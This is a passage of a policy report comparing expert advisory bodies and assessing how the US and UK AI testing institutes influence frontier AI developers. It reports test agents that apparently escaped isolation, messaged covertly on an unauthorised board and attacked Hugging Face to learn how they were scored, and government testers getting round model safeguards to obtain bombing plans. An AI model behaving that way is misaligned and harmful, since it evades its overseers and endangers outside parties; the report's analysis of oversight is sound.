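The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It identifies the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Most of its aviation recommendations go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers.

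The law makes it hard to quietly ignore a recommendation. The transport secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, staff then follow each recommendation until they close it, which usually takes several years. They mark it "closed, acceptable action" if the recipient has carried it out. Other labels cover an acceptable alternative, a newer recommendation that replaces the old one, and a refusal. PolicyRisk, a plain-language guide to American law, notes that the board must also send Congress a yearly list of the recommendations to the transport secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, with explanations from both sides.

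By this scoring, the board does very well. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, an older news article, reports the board's own figure, a success rate of almost 82% on more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. The record of the FAA, the aviation regulator, is somewhat weaker. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 recommendations that the board had sent to the FAA since 2000. The board had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptably handled or replaced them after a later crash.

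The board's 82% and the climate committee's 23% measure different things, so they don't show that accident investigators are almost four times as influential. The board counts what recipients eventually did, often after years of correspondence, while Dudley and colleagues counted the first written reply. The board also tends to ask for narrower changes, such as replacing a faulty heater on one type of airliner, which is much easier than changing how a country heats its homes. And a crash itself creates pressure to act, so some recipients would have fixed the fault without any recommendation.

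A regulator can resist a safety body's recommendation for years, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did after the loss of TWA Flight 800. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board, after vapour ignited in a nearly empty fuel tank. That December the National Transportation Safety Board recommended making the vapour in fuel tanks less flammable, for instance by pumping in nitrogen. The FAA preferred to remove sources of sparks, and advisory groups with strong industry membership twice judged nitrogen systems too expensive. Then the FAA's own engineers developed a simpler and lighter system. The agency issued a rule in 2008, nearly twelve years after the recommendation.

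The board's supporters can fairly argue that its persistence kept the idea under consideration until an affordable solution appeared. But the board's advice hardly changed during the delay, which suggests that the cost of the fix mattered more to the FAA than the quality of the advice.

More recently, the board's recommendations after a single accident drew both a fast response and a slow one. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* reports that the board issued urgent recommendations that March, after finding that the airspace design posed an intolerable risk. The transport secretary acted on them immediately. In January 2026, the board finished its investigation and made 50 recommendations. Six months later, the NTSB complained that many of the serious safety gaps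 were no closer to being fixed.

One of the 50 recommendations would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of others nearby. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that, in simulations, this equipment could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The Senate and the House of Representatives had each produced a bill but left for their August break without agreeing on a final version. Installing new equipment across whole fleets costs money and needs wider agreement than restricting helicopter flights, which one official could do in an afternoon.

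### Budget watchdogs

Climate committees and accident boards vary too much for statistical comparison. Fiscal councils, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, are more alike. They are independent bodies that check a government's budget forecasts and plans but can't set taxes or spending. Dozens of countries now have one, so economists can compare countries with and without them.

In a 2014 working paper, International Monetary Fund economists Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda used a new dataset to study 29 fiscal councils. Having a council was not in itself associated with healthier public finances. But budgets were stronger and forecasts more accurate where councils had safeguards against political interference, produced or assessed the government's forecasts, monitored its compliance with budget rules and appeared often in the media.

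In 2018, Roel Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues used an updated dataset to compare governments' budget forecasts with what later happened. They found that forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic where a fiscal council existed. Governments with a council also complied better with their own limits on deficits, debt or spending.

These results suggest that the design of an AI safety body matters, and that one with the right name but no independence may achieve nothing. But there are only a few dozen councils, and most date from after the 2008 financial crisis. Councils with legal independence often have good funding and press coverage too, so it is hard to tell which feature explains the results. Better forecasts are also a modest achievement, since in some countries the council writes the official forecast itself, and a government can receive an honest forecast and still borrow too much.

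### Why willing governments distort the comparison

Selection bias is a deeper problem for nearly all research of this kind, because governments choose whether to create an advisory body and how strong to make it. A finance minister who already wants to control borrowing is more likely to set up an independent council, but would also be more likely to control borrowing without one.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose twenty governments receive the same ten proposals for reducing frontier AI risks. Whatever their advisers say, the ten governments that are worried about AI would each adopt six proposals, and the ten that aren't would each adopt two. Eight of the worried governments set up a strong institute, but only two of the unworried ones do. The ten governments with strong institutes then adopt 5.2 proposals on average, and the ten without adopt 2.8. The institutes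 appear to have nearly doubled the number of proposals adopted, although they had no effect.

The gap that a researcher observes is the sum of two parts:

*observed gap = effect of the body + effect of the difference in willingness*

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 2.4 proposals. A researcher who could compare worried governments that have a body with worried governments that don't would find six proposals in each group and correctly conclude that the body had no effect. But nobody can measure willingness directly. Researchers can only estimate it from evidence such as past spending, election results and ministers' speeches, and whatever they miss still inflates the body's apparent effect.

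A simple comparison may also make some fiscal councils look worse than they are, because their countries set them up in response to trouble with public finances. Studying only the bodies that lasted creates another bias, since these are mostly the ones their governments could tolerate. After Hungary's fiscal council criticised the government's plans, for example, the government defunded the council at the end of 2010 and replaced it with a much weaker body.

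An outside requirement can help separate a body's effect from the government's existing willingness to act. From 2013 the European Union required countries that use the euro to have an independent body monitor their budget rules. Some of these countries would not have created one on their own, so comparing them before and after the requirement gives better evidence of the body's effect than comparing countries that wanted one with countries that did not. But a reluctant government can still give the required body little money or access.

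Britain's climate committee advises four governments. By its own latest scoring, Wales had made good or moderate progress on 12 of 16 recommendations, Scotland on 10 of 18, the British government on 21 of 43 and Northern Ireland on 4 of 18. All four have the same adviser, so its independence and expertise can't explain the differences. However, the recommendations differ, and the committee judged five of the Scottish ones too early to assess. The comparison suggests the government receiving the advice matters a great deal, but it doesn't show what any of the four would have done without the committee.

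The kind of advisory body that works in Britain may have much less influence in countries where politicians make decisions differently. A 2021 review, *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*, cites the view that Denmark's climate council had little influence because Danish parties settle climate policy by agreement among themselves.

### Laboratory rules backed by research money

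In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause on certain experiments, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to advise it on the danger. Scientists discussed possible safeguards at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and NIH issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

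The guidelines required stricter containment for experiments judged riskier, ranging from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with their own air supply. They banned a few experiments altogether. Institutions had to set up local committees to check the work. The guidelines were not law, but NIH could withdraw its grants from those who broke them, and few universities could afford to lose that money.

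The committee could only advise, but its advice mattered because NIH controlled the funding and chose to attach conditions to it. Within two years of the first warnings, American universities had a procedure with named people in charge. NIH also enforced its conditions. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried using altered genes to treat two patients abroad before he had permission at home. NIH found that he had broken its rules, and he lost research funding.

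Private companies didn't depend on NIH grants, so the guidelines didn't bind them. Many companies said they would follow the rules anyway, and NIH set up a voluntary scheme for them. In the late 1970s Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none. Some local governments went further. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, required every laboratory within its limits to follow the guidelines, whoever paid for the work.

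From 1978, NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research as experiments suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. This history may show that NIH started cautiously and adjusted as it learned, or that it imposed years of burdensome precautions against a danger that barely existed. The case is good evidence that advice can change conduct, but it is poor evidence that the advice reduced risk, because the absence of a disaster fits both readings.

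Compliance also weakened where NIH depended on researchers to report their own problems. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, it emerged that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported to NIH only a small fraction of the serious adverse events they were supposed to. The threat of losing a grant had little force when NIH didn't know what had gone wrong.

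### A respected office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that legislators would not have to rely on the president's experts or lobbyists. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. By the time it closed, it had produced about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to health technology, and governments in Europe had copied the idea.

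The office usually set out options and their likely consequences instead of recommending one. Its influence is therefore difficult to measure, because one can't count how often its recommendations were accepted. Individual cases are suggestive at best. In 1983 the office reported that there was little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so, but trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban.

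The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in his 1996 book *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that the Office of Technology Assessment became neutral to survive. Both parties sat on its board, so taking sides would have endangered it. Its neutrality earned it respect, but also meant that few legislators needed the office enough to defend it.

In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed that September. The new Republican majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending first. The office cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the federal budget, and its defenders included members of both parties. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still legally exists but has no staff or money.

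Some critics had complained that the studies took too long, often more than a year, and arrived after the debate had moved on. Others thought the office leaned towards the Democrats. Whichever complaint mattered more, the office's good work and reputation did not protect it from a change of government.

### Five features, and how far they carry over to AI

The five cases show what each feature can contribute and where AI would make that feature harder to use, but they differ in too many ways for a simple ranking.

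| Body | Duty to respond | Fixed reporting cycle | Own budget | Public reports | Partner able to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee | Yes | Yearly | No, ministries and devolved governments pay | Yes | Courts, for legal duties only |
| NTSB | Yes, within 90 days | After accidents, plus a yearly report | Yes, from Congress | Yes | FAA and other regulators |
| Fiscal councils | In some countries | Usually follows the budget year | Varies | Usually | Varies |
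| Recombinant DNA committee | No | Regular meetings | No, part of NIH | Yes | NIH, through grants |
| OTA | No | No, studies on request | Yes, from Congress | Yes | No |

**A legal duty to respond** would be the easiest feature to copy. It creates a written record that journalists, legislators and researchers can use, even when the government rejects the advice, as the British government has many times. *Progress in reducing emissions*, the UK government's reply to the climate committee's 2025 report, had to address all 43 recommendations. A parliament could require ministries to answer an AI safety institute in the same way. The deadline would need to be much shorter than 90 days, because a company could release a model and begin replacing it within that time. A duty on ministries also wouldn't cover developers, who make most of the important decisions about a model.

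A fixed reporting cycle suits problems that change slowly. The climate committee can repeat its advice for ten years because houses that overheated in 2011 still overheated in 2021. An AI institute couldn't usefully repeat a recommendation about a particular model for two years, because the model would be obsolete by then. The accident board, which reports after each event, is a better guide. For AI, the event could be a planned release or a serious incident. A yearly report would still help show whether governments and companies had kept earlier promises.

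The evidence on how best to fund these bodies is unclear. The climate committee gets its money from the government it criticises, which Averchenkova and colleagues call a clear shortcoming, though by 2018 they had found no evidence of harm. OTA had its own budget and lost all of it in a single year. The risk seems to depend on how easily politicians can punish a body, and a separate budget line doesn't stop them. Multi-year funding would give more protection. AI institutes also need more money than most advisory bodies, because they have to pay for computing power and compete with companies for scarce specialists. The climate committee, by comparison, managed with about thirty staff and an average of £3.7 million a year in its first decade.

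The older bodies' practice of reporting publicly only partly suits frontier AI. The climate committee can get much of what it needs from official statistics, and fiscal councils can check a forecast against the actual budget a year or two later. With frontier AI, a few companies hold the models, the test results and the records of how people use them. The accident board faces a similar problem with aircraft makers, but it has legal powers to demand records and take control of wreckage, and it brings manufacturers and airlines into its investigations under its own rules. It cannot make anyone act on what it finds. An AI institute that depends on voluntary access can't make companies share information or act on its findings. Even with full access, it might have to keep some findings secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen could help an attacker.

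A partner with the power to enforce made the clearest difference in the DNA case, where guidelines became a condition of funding almost at once. That method would work on university laboratories that use public money or public supercomputers. It would have much less effect on large AI developers, which raise their money privately, just as the NIH rules didn't apply to private biotechnology companies. Conditions in government contracts may be the nearest substitute, but a company can decline a contract if its other customers pay enough. A regulator with authority over every developer would close that gap, but it could still be slow. The FAA had authority over every American airline and took nearly twelve years to act on fuel tanks.

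## The United States: a testing centre remade by a new government

Unlike Congress's technology office, the US AI Safety Institute survived a change of government. Its staff still test AI models, though the Trump administration has renamed it twice, renegotiated its agreements with companies and given it new tasks. But security agencies and the White House now make the main federal decisions on frontier AI, and several states have passed their own binding rules.

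### From safety institute to standards centre

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), told agencies to write guidelines for testing AI and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Days later, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki, Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024 and the institute received $10 million that March. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August. By the end of the year, the institute had published the results of pre-release tests, run jointly with Britain, on one model from each company.

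President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The duty to report safety tests ended with it. The institute continued because it was an office within an existing agency and its agreements with the companies didn't depend on the order. The voluntary part of Biden's policy therefore outlasted the compulsory part. This doesn't show that voluntary arrangements are generally more durable, because the compulsory part rested on an order that any later president could revoke, and a law would have been much harder to remove.

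Kelly left in February 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

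Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The centre's work since then partly supports both views.

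### What survived

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI, later CAISSI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Director | Kelly for about a year | Two departures in 2026, then an acting director |
| Company agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | The same two, renegotiated, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Examples of published model tests | American models before release | Chinese models after release |

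The centre's agreements with AI companies survived the change of government best, and five companies have now agreed to work with it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models could do if somebody got past those safeguards. Sharing a model in this form takes a great deal of trust. Specialists from other agencies take part in the testing, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

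Its leadership has been much less stable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The report also mentions departures but gives no staff numbers. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join as employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profits, so the centre was at least trying to recruit.

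The centre's official tasks have moved towards national security and trade. NIST says the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control isn't among the examples, although the list leaves room for it. The centre also compares American models with foreign ones, looks for backdoors in rivals' systems and helps oppose foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. Defending the American industry abroad may make it harder for the centre to convince people that it judges that industry impartially.

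Some older projects continued. In February 2025 the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. After the second renaming, the partners finished DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. The test gives the government a new way to measure this risk, but nobody has yet reported that a developer changed a model because of it.

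An agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, might have more effect. NIST says the agreement supports evaluating AI models during federal procurement. If the buyers rejected models that performed badly, the centre would have a partner with some of the leverage that the National Institutes of Health had over university laboratories. However, the agreement provides for evaluation, and the buyers would decide whether to reject a model.

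The public now learns less about what the centre finds. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of certain systems. It still publishes guidance on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments that November on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps a person do more than they already could. (SI stands for "super intelligence".) The guide is useful to other testers, but legislators can't use it to find out whether a particular model is dangerous, nor can critics use it to hold a developer to account.

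In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, a commerce secretary can reshape the centre again just by announcing it. Even a law would give only limited protection, as the fate of Congress's technology office shows.

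The centre may have survived because it was cheap and could do things the new government wanted, such as assessing Chinese models. Large companies wanted it too. OpenAI suggested in its March 2025 proposals for the government's AI Action Plan that the institute become a single point of contact for companies, which would cooperate voluntarily in return for relief from state laws. Three months later, Lutnick made it industry's "primary point of contact". OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre's survival is therefore partly a sign that the companies it tests find it useful, which doesn't necessarily mean that it reduces risks.

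### The June order gives the decision to the NSA

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a new executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which deals mainly with cyberattacks. Lewis Brisbois attributes this shift in policy to the capabilities of new frontier models. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure for the most capable models:

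1. Security officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
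4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can prepare their defences.

Developers can decline all of this, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. CAISI's part is small. The order doesn't mention it, though officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency must consult the director of NIST, among others. Austin and Barsky (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, observe that the order puts the NSA and the Treasury in central oversight roles.

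The order came only four weeks after CAISI announced its newest testing agreements. CAISI was already testing unreleased models, although the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation. The order did raise the status of such tests, from an arrangement between companies and a small centre to a presidential instruction with named officials and a deadline.

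Because the order focuses narrowly on cyberattacks, the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen would not make a model "covered", so biological risks are left to CAISI's own voluntary agreements. The order also makes its tasks depend on agencies' existing funds. The August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't count how many developers use it.

The order is firmer about the government's own computers. The cybersecurity agency must issue binding directives to civilian departments, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. These measures could reduce the damage from AI-aided attacks even if no developer volunteered a model for testing.

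### Agents under test attack an outside company

In an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

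In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test scored them. The attack is one of the clearest cases so far of agents escaping their operators' control and harming an outsider, though it was far from a catastrophe.

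The victim, the developer and private investigators told the public what had happened. CAISI played no known part in discovering the attack. It was not well placed to do so, because its agreements and the June framework deal mainly with models nearing release, and this harm occurred during the developer's own tests. OpenAI later paused some of its training, but there is no sign that it did so on CAISI's advice.

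CAISI did contribute to the government's later response by helping to write October's ten incident practices. The work had begun before the attack. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such guidance, and Raunak and Cihon set out the problem in *AI Incident Management* (2026), at a workshop on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

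This looks much like one of Kingdon's policy windows. The May workshop covered many kinds of incident, including misuse and malfunctions, while the October practices focus on agents that break out of their operators' controls in training and testing. The July attack probably influenced that choice, but the centre could respond within three months partly because it had already consulted people.

The practices are mostly for developers. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims such as Hugging Face exposed. Parnes works for a company that sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in more guidance for victims, but the objection is fair. A company under attack needs to know quickly whose agents are responsible and whom to call. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish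 that its own agents were probably involved.

### A pledge and a task force

The next step was the White House accord of 29 September, which the Associated Press connects to alarming reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, he called the accord "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, described it as a set of voluntary commitments. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. CAISI would have been an obvious candidate for this, since it already had agreements with most of the signers, but the accord gives it no role.

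On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official documents, and CAISI became CAISSI. This matters less than the change in who runs AI policy, but the new name suggests a more distant subject than the models the centre tests, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far surpass people.

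On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton. Clayton had become director of national intelligence two months earlier and once chaired the agency that regulates financial markets. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the task force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

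The task force will also review how companies and agencies report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The review makes sense after July's incident, which the victim was the first to disclose publicly. But it will consider what the government can do with its existing powers, which leaves little room for a new legal duty to report. STL.News names officials responsible for consumer protection, defence technology and the federal workforce among the task force's other leaders, but nobody from the Commerce Department.

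In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions for AI misuse and act as the department's link with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the task force's mandate includes advice on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The department can charge people with crimes, while Clayton's group, like CAISSI, mainly gives advice.

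Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Both could happen, because access to officials often conflicts with independence from them.

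### The states impose duties

California passed a law on frontier AI a year before the accord. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

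The law defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically, might therefore not count as a critical incident.

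New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to have safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's starting date, so there can't yet be any record of enforcement.

Some state AI laws address risks that are not catastrophic. Illinois, for example, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and bans AI systems from providing therapy. These laws impose real duties but do very little about biological weapons or loss of control.

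In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models and asked a group of academics to advise him. They reported in June 2025, the legislature used some of their ideas, and he signed the new law that September. No national body ordered any of this. The expert advice that influenced the law came from a temporary state panel.

CAISI could still affect what companies do under California's law. Developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they take account of national standards, which NIST helps to write. A company could ignore a voluntary CAISI guideline, but leaving it out of a document that state law requires would be harder. California would then serve somewhat like the enforcement partner that the centre lacks in Washington. There is no evidence yet that any developer has changed its practice for this reason.

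The federal government has tried to limit state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for national legislation to override state laws that it says "stifle innovation". The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would set up a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state laws. Oversight might become stronger if Congress replaced California's duties with reporting to a well-funded CAISSI, but if it replaced them with voluntary agreements, the country would lose some of its few enforceable rules on frontier AI.

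### How far each step went, and who was responsible

On the five levels of action, the states and the security agencies have gone at least as far as the national testing centre:

| Step | Highest level reached | Part played by the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, 2024–2026 | Procedure | Negotiated them and runs the tests |
| June order | Procedure, partly secret | Only NIST's director has a role, as one of those consulted |
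| OpenAI's training pause after July | Changed conduct | None known |
| White House accord | Statement and a weak commitment | None assigned |
| October incident practices | Statement, until a company adopts them | Wrote them with two security agencies |
| Clayton's task force | Commitment to write a report | None announced |
| California's law | Rule | Possible influence through national standards |
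| New York's law | Rule, from January 2027 | None known |

The table leaves out some smaller changes in conduct, such as developers fixing weaknesses that American and British testers found together. These fixes are the best evidence that the centre changes what companies do.

The table may understate the centre's influence. Its testers had examined unreleased models for nearly two years before the June order, and experts from across the government took part. Officials who wrote the order may well have learned from those tests how quickly AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was improving. If so, the centre's work informed the order, and the NSA received the authority because it had more money, secrecy and political weight. That would be conceptual use in Weiss's sense, which a table of decisions can't show.

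The timing suggests that outside events, more than the testing centre, prompted these steps. The June order came after new models' capabilities had emerged, and the accord came after reports of escaped agents. The states acted through their own legislatures, and large companies pressed for a voluntary federal system that might spare them state rules. Most of these steps could have happened without a testing centre. The main exception is the October practices, which drew on the centre's experience of testing frontier models and on a workshop it helped to run.

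The public evidence therefore supports crediting CAISI with technical guidance and some product fixes, but not with the larger decisions. This could change if the government released the papers behind the June order. The case for crediting CAISI would be much stronger if an early draft cited the centre's results, and weaker if the draft relied on companies' own announcements.

There is even less evidence that risk has fallen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that in under 12 hours, all four supplied information that could help someone carry out a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Each model refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account, but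 the testers got around the safeguards every time. Outside experts judged the plans workable.

The GAO ran only four tests and did not repeat them on older models, so its results can't show whether the danger has risen or fallen. Explosives and attacks on power stations also differ from the biological and cyber risks that CAISI focuses on. Even so, two of the four models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been working with the centre since 2024.

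## Britain: a well-funded testing institute without legal powers

The American centre has worked closely with Britain's AI Security Institute, which is larger and better funded. Britain is therefore a good test of how far money and expertise can change developers' conduct without legal powers.

### From taskforce to security institute

The institute that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce had just over 30 technical researchers early on. In its latest annual report, the science ministry, DSIT (2026), said the institute had more than 100, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had secured access agreements with the major developers. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* reports that staff have come from universities, safety organisations and AI companies, and that many took a pay cut.

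The institute received £66 million for the financial year 2025–26. DSIT's (2025) research spending plans then allowed £60 million a year until 2030 to maintain current operations. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026, equal to half of the £240 million planned for those four years. The announcement followed a summer of incidents with escaped AI agents, and came two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in a common programming language. These events probably helped the institute's case for money, as extreme weather helped the climate committee's advice.

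Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the institute's change of name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

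AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticises the new emphasis, interpreting the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI, which carry security risks of their own. But the institute's work on catastrophic risk changed less than its new name suggests. Biological weapons and cyberattacks remained central, and Kyle wrote that the government couldn't ignore the possibility of harm from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

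### Access that others can withhold

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the young institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The MPs asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused access, contrary to what companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit.

In September 2026 the obstacle was the American government. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The institute confirmed in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

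On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* describes this as the reversal of a White House ban after lobbying by the minister. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, however, points out that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan didn't name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

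Both companies had worked with the institute for more than a year, so the episode is little evidence of their own unwillingness to cooperate. If the reports are right, a voluntary agreement between a British institute and an American company lasts only as long as the American government tolerates it. Narayan seemed to accept this, telling reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

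### How a test could lead to action

Once the institute has a model, its work can affect the outside world through six steps:

1. **Access.** A developer lets the institute examine a model, usually with some information about its safeguards.
2. **Test.** Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or to bypass the safeguards.
3. **Private report.** The institute tells the developer, in confidence, what it found.
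4. **Fix.** The developer changes the model, the safeguards around it or the way it deals with suspicious users.
5. **Retest.** The institute checks whether the old attack still works and looks for new ones.
6. **Advice to ministers.** The institute explains what the results mean for the country, and the government decides whether to do anything.

A failure at any step can stop the process. A developer might dispute the finding, or fix only the attack the testers demonstrated and leave the underlying weakness in place. Ministers might receive excellent advice but have no law that lets them act on it. The reports are private, so outsiders mostly learn about the middle steps when a company chooses to describe them.

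### What OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institute. These accounts are the best public evidence that the institute changes what developers do.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what it counts as misuse. It also built configurations that let the testers examine parts of the system separately.

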